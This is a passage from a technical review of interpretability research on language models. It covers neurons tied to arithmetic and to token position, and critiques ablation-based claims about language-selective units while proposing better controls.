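Nikankin and colleagues moved from MLP outputs to individual MLP neurons. They propose that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. The pattern can be a range of numbers, identical operands, numbers with a given remainder (such as 2 when divided by 5), or certain digits in certain places. For division, it can also be a small set of answers.

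They used only prompts with single-token answers and operands from 0 to 300. For each operator, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and classified them as follows.

1. Record the neuron's activation at the equals sign for every pair of operands.
2. If the pattern concerns the answer, multiply each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer.
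3. List the k prompts that fit the pattern and the k prompts with the highest values.
4. Accept the label if the two lists share at least 60% of their prompts.

This gave at least one label to 91% of the neurons. But the fixed 60% threshold is much stricter for some patterns than for others. About 10% of numbers end in 2, so an unrelated neuron would share about 10% of its top prompts with a list of prompts whose first operand ends in 2. For "the first operand is even", it would share about 50%. The threshold is therefore six times the chance overlap for the first label but only 1.2 times for the second. Nikankin and colleagues chose it after estimating the numbers of false labels by hand.

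Zeroing all the neurons with a given label lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern. The drop was generally smaller on prompts that did not fit. This is good evidence that the patterns matter to the answers, but not that every labelled neuron responds to an arithmetic operation. For example, neuron 10226 in layer 16 got three labels for operands from 0 to 50 or 0 to 100, but its output vector promotes no obvious set of answers. It might also respond to small numbers in prompts that involve no addition.

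All four models in the study have multi-digit number tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

### Neurons for the units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel and colleagues included both kinds of model. They looked for MLP neurons that respond to one digit place in a three-digit calculation, using 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carrying. For the units place, they grouped prompts by their last digits, so 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 are both in the group 7 + 1. They then calculated each neuron's Fisher score, which is high when the neuron's average activation differs greatly between groups and its activation varies little within each group.

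The selected neurons were tested by copying their values from one addition to another. If the model is computing 347 + 231 = 578 and the units neurons get their values from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer should become 573. The results are the shares of additions in which only the intended digit of the model's answer changed.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
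| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

In these models each number was one token, so the neurons could not have been detecting separate digit tokens. Baeumel and colleagues report similar groups in Gemma 2 9B, but that result is less surprising because each digit of a three-digit number in Gemma has its own token and position.

The swaps don't establish what the neurons represent. In the main tests, the two sums shared one operand, as in 123 + 456 and 123 + 562. Copying the last digit of the second operand from 123 + 562 into 123 + 456 would change the answer's last digit from 9 to 5, and so would copying the last digit of the answer. A neuron that only represents an operand's digit could therefore be mistaken for one that adds.

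The groups were also very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the three, so membership is weak evidence about any one neuron. The top 100 neurons for addition and subtraction overlapped by 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. With 14,336 neurons per layer, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.7%. So some of the strongest neurons respond to digits under both operators, but most appear on only one operator's list.

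### The same calculation in prose and code

Naganna and colleagues applied Nikankin and colleagues' classification to neurons that were important in symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. The table shows how often a shared neuron in Llama 3 8B got exactly the same label types in all three formats, and the average similarity of its labels between two formats (the number found in both divided by the number found in either).

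| Operator | Same labels in all three formats | Average similarity between two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.67 |
| Average | 30.6% | 0.75 |

A neuron can have several labels, and gaining or losing any one of them counts as a mismatch in the first column. The second column suggests that most neurons changed their labels only partly. Still, a full list of heuristics based on symbolic sums would be at least partly wrong for about 70% of these neurons in another format.

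Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' values from the correct run to the incorrect one. When the correct run used code or word problems and the incorrect one used symbols, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the values of random neurons corrected almost none.

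These results are strong evidence that the neurons affect the answer in every format. But the correct answer was the same single token in each format, so a neuron that only raises the score of "83" could be important in all three and could correct a wrong answer when copied. In symbolic addition, about 79% of the labels on the shared neurons concerned the answer, not the operands. The researcher could separate calculating the answer from writing it by testing whether the same neurons matter when the model only has to repeat "83" from earlier in the prompt.

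### Adding six months to August

Calculations whose answers are not numbers help separate adding from writing a numeral. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on tasks including ordinary sums and questions such as which month is six months after August. The month questions contain no digits, "+" or "plus", and the answer to this one is "February", not 14.

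Feucht and colleagues first searched for small subspaces of the residual stream where copying values from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predicted way. Before the MLP of layer 18, they could replace the starting month or the number of months separately with more than 95% success. After that MLP, replacing the starting month worked far less often, but replacing the result worked almost perfectly. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs.

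They then copied the result between tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a month question tended to produce "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14. The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of these cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. The model therefore seems to work out 6 + 8 = 14 before converting 14 to February. Even when the model had answered the original month question incorrectly, the copied value produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

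To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of each neuron's output vector d lies in the subspace for the result,

ω = ‖R d‖ / ‖d‖

where R projects onto the subspace. A random vector would have an ω of about √(16/4,096) = 0.06 in the 16-dimensional subspace for addition, and they required more than 0.4. Because the score uses only weights, a neuron can't get a high value just because the prompts differ in length or punctuation.

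In layer 18, 28 neurons passed the test for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28, except one for hours. Zeroing the 28 lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of the layer's MLP lowered it to 86%.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neurons with period 10 depend on the sum's last digit, so they can't distinguish 4 from 14, but those with period 20 can. Two neurons with period 2 separate odd sums from even ones, and zeroing just these two made wrong answers next to the correct sum more likely.

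These neurons would be hard to find with an ordinary localizer. If a gated neuron is positive for half of all sums and equally negative for the other half, its average over all sums is zero, and its AUROC against a control value of zero is only 0.5.

In the month, weekday and hour questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons read the two inputs separately. Neuron 8887's activation, for example, is the product of two factors, as in any gated MLP. One factor is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other is large when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. The neuron therefore depends on a combination of both inputs, so it isn't a detector for a single token.

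*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) used a different method on the same model, ranking neurons by how strongly small changes in them affected the prediction. The top 40 on arithmetic prompts included between 60.7% and 93.3% of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. The two papers share three authors, so the overlap supports the method more than it independently replicates the finding.

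Shilov and colleagues also grouped neurons that were often important together across ten million prompts, without specifying tasks in advance. One group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 affected many addition prompts. It also mattered in a sentence about 43 active cases, "40 at the border and", where the correct next word is "three". Without the group, the model gave "four" a higher probability than "three". The group therefore also works in prose where the answer is a number word, but the calculation in this example is 43 − 40, so "addition" may be too narrow a name for what the group does.

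### Which labels survive a change of form

The best-supported arithmetic label is "helps to represent the sum", applied to the layer-18 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, especially the 16 that also passed the cut for months. The 12 that failed that cut are not necessarily tied to numerals. The largest sum in the month questions is 36, so neurons with periods of 50 or 100 have little to contribute there.

Calling even these neurons "addition neurons" goes beyond the evidence. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that require counting backwards, such as which month is four months before July. If the same neurons also represented the answer to a subtraction, they would be neurons for the result of a calculation. If they also responded when the model just repeated a number, "number neurons" would be more accurate.

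Labels based on digit places or remainders fit the periodic neurons reasonably well, since a neuron with period 10 depends on the units digit of the sum. But Feucht and colleagues selected 28 neurons in one layer, Nikankin and colleagues 200 in each of 16 layers, and Baeumel and colleagues more than half of each layer. Evidence about one of the larger groups does not apply to every neuron in it. Labels have the least support for neurons identified only from symbolic sums, because even among neurons that matter in all three formats, most change at least one label between formats.

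### Checks for arithmetic neurons

The easiest way to remove digit tokens is to write the numbers as words. "Forty-seven" may take several tokens where "47" takes one, so researchers should match the token lengths of additions and controls within each written form. They should also analyse correctly answered prompts separately from the rest, since a neuron may be inactive only because the model failed to calculate.

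To test whether a neuron responds to the difficulty of a sum, a researcher can compare sums such as 213 + 586, which needs no carrying, and 278 + 596, which does. Both have the same number of tokens whether the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits or groups of three, and both answers, 799 and 874, are three digits long.

Plus signs outside arithmetic can help show whether a supposed addition neuron only detects the symbol. In code, "first + last" may join two pieces of text, and a plus sign also begins an international telephone number. A neuron that fires on these as strongly as on "36 + 47" probably responds to the symbol rather than to addition.

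Repeating the search in a model with a different tokenizer shows whether a kind of neuron depends on how numbers are split. Neuron indices don't correspond between models, so the researcher has to compare what the neurons do. Gemma 2 has no token for 417, so it couldn't have a three-digit-token detector like the one that might explain neuron 7101 in Llama 3. A neuron that counts digits could still respond to the same numbers, so the researcher should test "045" in both models.

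Adding a comma to a number can also change how it is split within a single model. Llama 3.1 divides 12345 into "123" and "45", but 12,345 into "12", a comma and "345". A neuron that represents the size of the number should activate similarly on the last token of both versions, while a detector for two-digit tokens would respond to "45" in the first and "12" in the second.

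## Neurons that respond to position in the text

A positional neuron is an MLP neuron whose activation depends mainly on where a token is in the text. It can look selective for a task when two sets of prompts end at different positions, as short templates often do.

### Measuring dependence on position

While counting dead neurons in OPT, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only at the first few positions, whatever the text. To search for positional neurons systematically, they calculated the mutual information between position and firing. This measures how much a token's position reduces the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. For texts of T tokens,

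I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p ln(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) ln((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

where f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, and f is its firing frequency over all positions. Voita and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens and counted a neuron as positional if I exceeded 0.05.

If a neuron always fires at certain positions and never fires elsewhere, every f_p is 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to

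I = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f).

This is also the highest score that any neuron with frequency f can reach. These three neurons are invented.

| Neuron | f | I, in nats | Share of highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at exactly 5% of positions | 5% | 0.20 | 100% |
| Fires only at the first 10 positions | 0.49% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Fires on 70% of tokens in the first half of a text and 30% in the second | 50% | 0.08 | 12% |

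The second neuron falls below the cut-off even though position completely determines when it fires, and it would still fail with base-2 logarithms, which would raise its score to 0.045. The third neuron passes, although position removes only 12% of the uncertainty about whether it fires. A neuron that fires only at the start of a text must fire across at least the first 18 of the 2,048 positions to pass. Localizer prompts are often shorter than 18 tokens, so the search is least sensitive to the neurons most likely to mislead a localizer.

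One remedy is to apply the formula to texts about as long as the prompts. The second neuron scores 0.50 on texts of 50 tokens. Another remedy is to divide I by its highest possible value, as in the last column, but this requires a minimum number of firings, because a neuron that fired once in five million tokens would reach 46% by chance.

Content can also vary with position. Many code files begin with import statements, so a neuron that detects imports would fire mostly at early positions in code and could be mistaken for a positional neuron. Voita and colleagues checked for this by comparing neurons' activity on encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and code. The strongest positional neurons had the same pattern in all three.

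### Patterns in OPT and GPT-2

Voita and colleagues sorted positional neurons by how their firing frequency changes with position.

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the text goes on.
- Neurons with both extremes always fire in some ranges and never fire in others. Most have a single boundary, and fire only before it or only after it.
- Neurons with one extreme have ranges where they always fire or ranges where they never do, but not both.
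- The remaining neurons depend strongly on position without reaching either extreme.

Each type has a strong and a weak version. In the first three types, a strong neuron's frequency in the relevant ranges is exactly 0 or 1, while a weak neuron's is only close to 0 or 1.

The second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. The ranges of positions where they fire have similar shapes but start at different points, so together they cover every position and none is redundant. If the prompts in one set end at positions far enough from those in another, at least one of these neurons is likely to fire at the end of the prompts in only one set.

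Oscillatory neurons were the most common type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but the larger models had none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with both extremes also disappeared, and more neurons had only one. Such a neuron might never fire in the first 500 tokens and then fire on some words but not others. A researcher comparing short and long prompts could mistake it for a neuron that responds to a topic in the long ones.

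Gurnee and colleagues applied the same procedure to GPT-2 models and found positional neurons with a variety of patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Some recurred in models trained from different random seeds, which the researchers found surprising because the model could have learned the same information directly in its position embeddings. Because positional neurons can recur in this way, finding a similar "addition neuron" in several versions of GPT-2 does not rule out position as the cause.

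### How position imitates a task

The invented neuron that fires at the first four positions separates "36 + 47 =" from "The capital of Peru is" because the first prompt ends at position four and the second at position five. Few neurons are likely to switch at exactly that point. The problem grows if the researcher uses few-shot prompts, which put several solved examples before the question. Suppose the control prompts contain solved questions about capitals and are 40 tokens long, while the sums still have four. Under last-token pooling, a neuron that switches only once now separates the sets if it switches at any of the 36 points between positions 4 and 40.

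Changing the pooling rule does not solve this. The table compares each neuron's pooled value on the sums with its pooled value on the few-shot prompts.

| Neuron | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at positions 1 to 4, 0 elsewhere | 2 against 0 | 2 against 0.2 | 2 against 2 |
| 2 at positions 1 to 20, 0 elsewhere | 2 against 0 | 2 against 1 | 2 against 2 |
| 2 from position 5 onward, 0 before | 0 against 2 | 0 against 1.8 | 0 against 2 |

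With maximum pooling, the first two neurons no longer separate the sets, but the third still separates them perfectly. The researcher might call it a neuron for recalling facts.

### Position, line length and place in a template

Absolute position is the number of tokens from the start of the text. A unit may instead respond to the distance from a delimiter, such as the last newline. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found ten features that each respond to a range of character counts since the last newline, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. These features are directions that a separate algorithm extracted from the model's activations, not single neurons. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that represents the count had a large effect only where the next token was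 a newline, so the model uses the count mainly for line breaks.

A neuron that tracked line length in characters could respond differently to prompts with the same number of tokens. "Peru's capital is" and "36 + 47 =" each have four tokens in many tokenizers, but the first has 17 characters and the second has nine.

A third possibility is that a neuron responds to a token's place within a template. In "83 − 36 =", the number 36 is the third token of the text, the third token of its line, the second number and the number to subtract. A neuron that fires on 36 could be responding to any of these properties. The table shows where four hypothetical neurons would fire, assuming each word, number and symbol is one token.

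| Prompt | Third token of the text | Third token of a line | Second number mentioned | Number to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 − 36 = | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Here is a question: 83 − 36 = | "a" | "a" | 36 | 36 |
| The same, with a newline after the colon | "a" | "a" and 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Subtract 36 from 83 | "from" | "from" | 83 | 36 |

Only the last prompt separates the order in which the numbers appear from their roles in the calculation. A detector for the token "36" would match the final column in every row, so the researcher also needs prompts with other numbers, such as "36 − 12 =".

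Searches for neurons that respond to entities have the same weakness. If every country appears in a prompt like "The capital of Peru is" and every person in one like "Obama was born in", a neuron that fires at the fourth position will respond to the countries' names and not the people's.

### Learned absolute and rotary encodings

How easily a neuron can respond to position depends partly on how the model encodes it. GPT-2 and OPT use learned absolute embeddings. As *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025) explains, a model of this kind adds a separate vector to the token embedding at each position,

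e_t = E(x_t) + p_t

where E(x_t) depends only on the token and p_t only on its position. If we ignore attention and normalization, a first-layer neuron with input weights w receives w · E(x_t) + w · p_t. Suppose the first term stays between −1 and 1 for all tokens, while the second is 5 at the first ten positions and −5 afterwards. With ReLU, the neuron's activation is between 4 and 6 at the first ten positions and 0 everywhere else.

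Llama, Mistral and Qwen use rotary encoding, in which each attention head rotates pairs of numbers in its queries and keys by an angle proportional to position. This adds no position vector to the residual stream. If the angle is 10 degrees per token, a query at position 12 turns by 120 degrees and a key at position 9 by 90. The attention score depends on the difference of 30 degrees, which stays the same if both tokens move 100 places. *SeqPE* (2025) notes that shifting all positions by the same amount leaves rotary encoding unchanged.

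Absolute position can still enter a rotary model through the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token 1/4 of it at position 4, 1/5 at position 5 and 1/40 at position 40. If the first token's value vector is distinctive, the head's output encodes the position, and a later MLP neuron could fire only at positions 1 to 4, where the share exceeds 0.22. The signal is much clearer near the start, because the share falls by 0.05 between positions 4 and 5 but by only 0.0006 between positions 40 and 41.

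Voita and colleagues found that the causal mask is enough to produce positional neurons. They trained a 125-million-parameter model without positional encoding, and it still developed many strong positional neurons. None were oscillatory after 300,000 training batches, although a matching model with absolute embeddings had developed oscillatory neurons by then. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that models with only the mask could learn a bias toward the beginning of a sequence, but not toward the end.

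### What is known about rotary models

There is little evidence on positional MLP neurons in rotary models. Gurnee and colleagues included a small rotary model, Pythia-160M, in some experiments, but their examples of positional neurons come from GPT-2. The studies of rotary models measure other parts of the network.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, averaged a model's internal vectors at each position over 32,000 texts, so that differences in content largely cancelled out. In a version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) with rotary position embeddings, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct averages after the first layer, but all positions did by layer 7.

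Dong and colleagues then removed the position-specific part of these vectors from attention. Doing this for the first four tokens raised perplexity from 6.06 to over 1,000, while doing it for tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.11. They conclude that later tokens get their positional information largely from the first few. But the intervention also weakened the attention sink, so the loss of positional information may not explain all of the rise in perplexity.

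Absolute position also affects attention scores in rotary models, as Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) found in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* They predicted each score from the distance between the two tokens, then measured how much more of the variance absolute position explained. The columns give the position of the attending token.

| Model | 1 to 5 | 6 to 12 | 13 to 25 | 26 to 50 | 201 to 256 |
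|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.296 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.313 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.254 | 0.065 | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

The effect is strongest at the positions that a four-token sum occupies. Part of it probably reflects the attention sink, because the first token makes up a large share of what an early token can attend to. Removing the causal mask reduced the values in the first column by 49% to 80%, which is evidence that the mask is a major cause, but the models had been trained only with the mask, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

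In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for single residual-stream dimensions whose values rise or fall steadily with position. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings and found such dimensions in several models with rotary position embeddings, including dimension 213 in Mistral-7B.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues changed how the model processed tokens 400 to 600. Lowering these tokens' position numbers by 200 hardly affected dimension 213, but preventing them from attending to the first 400 tokens changed it sharply. The dimension therefore depends mainly on how many earlier tokens a token can attend to. They left out the first 30 tokens, where values are often extreme, so their results do not cover the positions where most localizer prompts end.

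These studies make it plausible that rotary models have positional MLP neurons, especially ones with a boundary near the start of the text. None of them counts such neurons, so a researcher working with Llama or Qwen has to test her own candidates.

### The prefix-shift test

The most direct test is to put neutral text, with no numbers, operators or country names, in front of the prompts. This moves the sum to a later position without changing it. In this example, the researcher adds prefixes of the same length to both sets of prompts. The early neuron fires at positions 1 to 4, and the oscillatory neuron fires at positions 1 to 4, 11 to 14 and 21 to 24. Each entry compares the neuron's activation at the end of the sum with its activation at the end of the capital prompt.

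| Prefix | Sum ends at | Capital prompt ends at | Early neuron | Oscillatory neuron | Addition neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 2 against 0 | 2 against 0 | 2 against 0 |
| 10 tokens | 14 | 15 | 0 against 0 | 2 against 0 | 2 against 0 |
| 17 tokens | 21 | 22 | 0 against 0 | 2 against 2 | 2 against 0 |

A single prefix of 10 tokens would not expose the oscillatory neuron, because its pattern repeats every 10 positions. The researcher should therefore try prefixes of many lengths, with several different texts at each length, both with and without a final newline. If the prefix ends in a newline, a neuron that responds to position within the line responds exactly as it did without a prefix, so that prefix would not expose it.

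A variation is to add a one-token prefix only to the sums, so that "36 + 47 =" ends at position 5, like the capital prompt. If the difference between the sets disappears, position probably caused it.

A prefix can also move the attention sink. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the start-of-text token in Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, the sink followed it. If the model uses such a token, it should therefore stay first, with the prefix after it. If the model doesn't use one, every prompt in the comparison should have a prefix that begins with the same word.

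In GPT-2 and OPT, researchers can change a sentence's position without adding text before it. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) gives code that makes a sentence start at position 10 instead of 0 by changing which position embeddings the model uses. This avoids any effect of a prefix's content, but the shifted input could still affect neurons because it is unlike the training texts, which normally start at position 0. The method is uninformative for models with rotary position embeddings, where shifting every position by the same amount changes nothing.

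### Other checks for positional neurons

Before adding prefixes, the researcher can plot a candidate neuron's firing frequency against position, with separate curves for the sums, the capital prompts and ordinary text. If the curves match at the positions they share, the neuron probably responds to position. Very short prompts share only a few positions, so adding prefixes of different lengths makes the plot more informative.

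Prompts with the same token count end at the same position, but their numbers or names may still appear at different positions. Swapping the parts of a prompt can test for this effect. If a neuron fires on 47 in "36 + 47 =" and on 36 in "47 + 36 =", it is responding to the second position in the template, not to a particular number. Researchers can also reorder the solved examples in few-shot prompts.

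A researcher can also calculate a separate AUROC at each position, comparing sums with capital prompts that end there. A neuron that responds only to position scores 0.5 at every position. A neuron that responds to sums only within the first 20 positions would score 1 up to position 20 and 0.5 after it. Its average over 40 positions would be 0.75, which could be mistaken for a weak response to addition everywhere. The separate scores would support a narrower label, such as "sums near the start of a text".

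## Ablation tests and the dispute over language-selective units

Ablation can show that a model uses a unit, but not what it uses the unit for. If ablating a unit lowers accuracy on sums, the model's answers depended on that unit, but the unit may not do the addition. It might instead carry the digits to a later layer, or keep the other values in its layer within their usual range.

An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous. If two neurons carry the same information, removing one may have no effect unless the researcher also removes the other.

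### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces the unit's value with 0, mean ablation with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation (also called activation patching) with its value on another prompt. The table shows what each does to three invented units.

| Usual values of the unit | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 20, standard deviation 2 | 0, which is 10 standard deviations too low | 20, a typical value | Another value near 20 |
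| Around 0, standard deviation 1 | 0, a typical value | 0, a typical value | Another value near 0 |
| 3 on half of all prompts, −3 on the rest | 0, which never occurs | 0, which never occurs | 3 or −3 |

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom zero, so zeroing a unit can put a model in a state it never reaches on its own. Any damage may then come from that unnatural state rather than from losing what the unit carried. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations are an extreme case, since zeroing them destroys the model's performance but replacing them with their averages has no effect. Mean ablation is usually gentler, but as the third unit shows, an average can also be a value that never occurs. Resampling always gives a value the unit does take, but that value may not fit the other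 units' values, which still come from the original prompt.

The choice of source prompt determines what resampling tests. Suppose a unit has the value 6 on every sum and 0 on every capital prompt. Replacing its value on one sum with its value on another changes nothing, even if the model needs the 6 to add. Replacing it with the 0 from a capital prompt would disrupt the addition if the model needs the 6.

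Zeroing a residual-stream dimension also erases what every earlier block wrote there, not just one block's contribution.

### Zeroing 1% of a model

The best-known claim based on ablation is that language models contain a "language network". AlKhamissi and colleagues took their materials from brain research: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They ranked residual-stream units by Welch's t and ablated the top-ranked units in ten models. They tested the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly cover grammar, and on GLUE, which covers broader language understanding. As a control, they ablated the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model, with three draws per model.

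These are averages of their results over the ten models and three benchmarks.

| Share of units ablated | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

After losing 1% of their units, the models could no longer write coherently. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were ablated instead. On BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 51.4%.

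The models differed greatly in how many units they could lose before failing. Ablating 0.125% of the units lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than 2. LLaMA-2-13B lost 6 points at 0.125%, 16 at 0.25% and 41 at 0.5%. Such a jump could mean that the larger set included a few units the whole model depends on, or that a language network fails once enough of it is removed.

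AlKhamissi and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence. On new material, the selected units responded more strongly to sentences than to equations, C++ code or random characters with the same number of tokens. The selected units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did, but only in small sets. Sets of 0.5% or 1% of a model's units showed no significant advantage in either of two brain datasets. The brain data therefore provide little separate support for the 1% set, whose removal did the most damage.

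### Twelve words and twelve tokens

Twelve non-words usually take more tokens than twelve familiar words, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to at most 12 tokens. Each word takes at least one token, so every 12-word input had exactly 12 tokens after the cut. Neither prompt length nor absolute position can therefore explain the selection.

The cut creates a different problem, because the localizer used the value at the last token. One of the sentences, "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", ends with the token "diplomacy" if each word is one token. One of the non-word strings begins "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs elibonce", and a tokenizer might split it as follows.

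| Tokens 1 to 4 | Tokens 5 to 8 | Tokens 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ot, m, omp, vo | det, ler, ence, f | rot, mog, s, el |

The cut leaves "el", the start of a non-word, as the last token. A unit that only distinguishes complete words from fragments would separate the two sets well. So would a unit that tracks how common the next token is, since a common word can follow a finished phrase but only another fragment is likely to follow "el". Both units would also tend to respond more to sentences than to random characters, so the tests on new material do not rule them out.

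A better control would use real words in scrambled order, with the same final word in both sets. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded the selected units' responses to scrambled sentences but did not use those responses to select units.

### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues reject the inference from these results to a language network. Their argument has three premises.

1. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer.
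2. A method that selects units by differences in activation tends to select these outliers because they are so large.
3. Damaging outliers harms the model in general. Even storing their values imprecisely is disastrous for performance.

If all three premises are true, ablating outliers could explain the loss of language without positing a language network. Work on quantization and on zeroing outlier dimensions gives good support to the first and third premises. The second is much less secure, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by Welch's t rather than the raw difference.

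Welch's t does not depend on a unit's scale. With 240 prompts in each set and the same standard deviation s in both, t is about 11 times the difference in means divided by s. These three invented units would reach a t of 20 at the following differences.

| Unit | Mean | Standard deviation | Difference needed | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 18% |
| Outlier | 20 | 2 | 3.7 | 18% |
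| Steady outlier | 20 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 1.8% |

An outlier therefore ranks high only if its values vary little within each set, as the third unit's do, or differ substantially between sentences and non-words.

As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only the grammatical sentences for each point of grammar, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran their t-based localizer on two halves of the data. If outliers ranked high whatever the contrast, the localizer would have selected the same units in both halves. The overlap was 1.03%, about what two random selections of 1% of units would share. In the real searches, no unit ranked in the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar in any model, which also counts against the idea that every contrast selects the same outliers.

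This is good evidence against the second premise as Hanna and colleagues state it, but the language units could still be artifacts. The control used only grammatical English sentences, so it could not detect outliers whose activations differ between English and fragments of non-words. Such a difference is plausible, especially in the last layer, where many outlier dimensions vary with the frequency of the predicted token.

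The localizer could select a dimension with massive activations even if its value is not large at the token being measured. LLaMA2-7B's two spike dimensions have extreme values at the first token but usually ordinary ones at the twelfth. One of them could therefore reach the top 1% because of a small, consistent difference at the last token. If the ablation then set that dimension to zero at every token, it would also remove the spike at the first token.

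A direct test would compare the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected with a list of each model's outliers and spike dimensions. Hanna and colleagues argue from the general properties of outliers instead of making this comparison. They therefore offer another possible explanation for the ablation results but do not show that it is correct.

### Why random controls are weak

A random control shows that removing a random 1% of the units is usually harmless. But a random draw rarely contains many outliers, so the control does not test the effect of removing a set that includes them.

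In LLaMA2-7B, the two spike dimensions stay extreme for 29 layers, so 58 of the 131,072 units have massive activations. If a fraction q of all units is chosen at random, the chance that it includes at least one of these 58 is about 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁸.

| Share ablated | Units ablated | At least one spike unit | Both spike dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125% | 164 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.25% | 328 | 14% | 0.5% |
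| 0.5% | 655 | 25% | 2% |
| 1% | 1,310 | 44% | 6% |

Three random draws of 0.125% of units would all miss the spike units about 80% of the time. At 1%, there is an 83% chance that at least one of three draws contains a spike unit, yet ablating the random sets lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average score by only 1.6 points. Ablating one such unit is therefore probably not enough to wreck the model. If a localizer selected both spike dimensions, ablating them could do far more damage, and a random control would seldom reproduce that damage.

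Ablating random units sometimes hurt performance too. In Gemma-2B, ablating a random 1% lowered the average score from 69.7 to 60.3, while ablating a random 0.5% lowered it by less than a point. The 1% result is an average of three draws. If two of them had no effect, the third must have lowered the score by about 28 points, close to the 31-point drop from ablating the model's language units.

A magnitude-matched control would be more informative. For each selected unit, the researcher picks another unit in the same layer whose activations have a similar average size and spread, but whose t is near zero. Zeroing then moves both units about equally far from their usual values. If zeroing the selected units still does much more damage, size cannot be the reason. The study that compared whole distributions of activations across languages used a similar control.

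Matching fails for the most extreme units because nothing else in the layer is as large as a spike. The researcher can instead leave these units intact and repeat the ablation on the rest of the selected set. If the model's output stays grammatical, the few units she left out caused most of the original damage. If its grammar still fails, she can set the outlier objection aside for the units she ablated.

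Another check for artifacts is to change the type of ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that ablating their grammar units still reduced accuracy more than ablating random units when they used mean ablation instead of zeroing, so setting activations to an unnatural value of zero is unlikely to explain that result. The effect varied greatly between models, however. In the zeroing experiment, accuracy fell by 20.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7% in Mistral-7B, but by only 0.8% in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

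### Units for theory of mind and arithmetic

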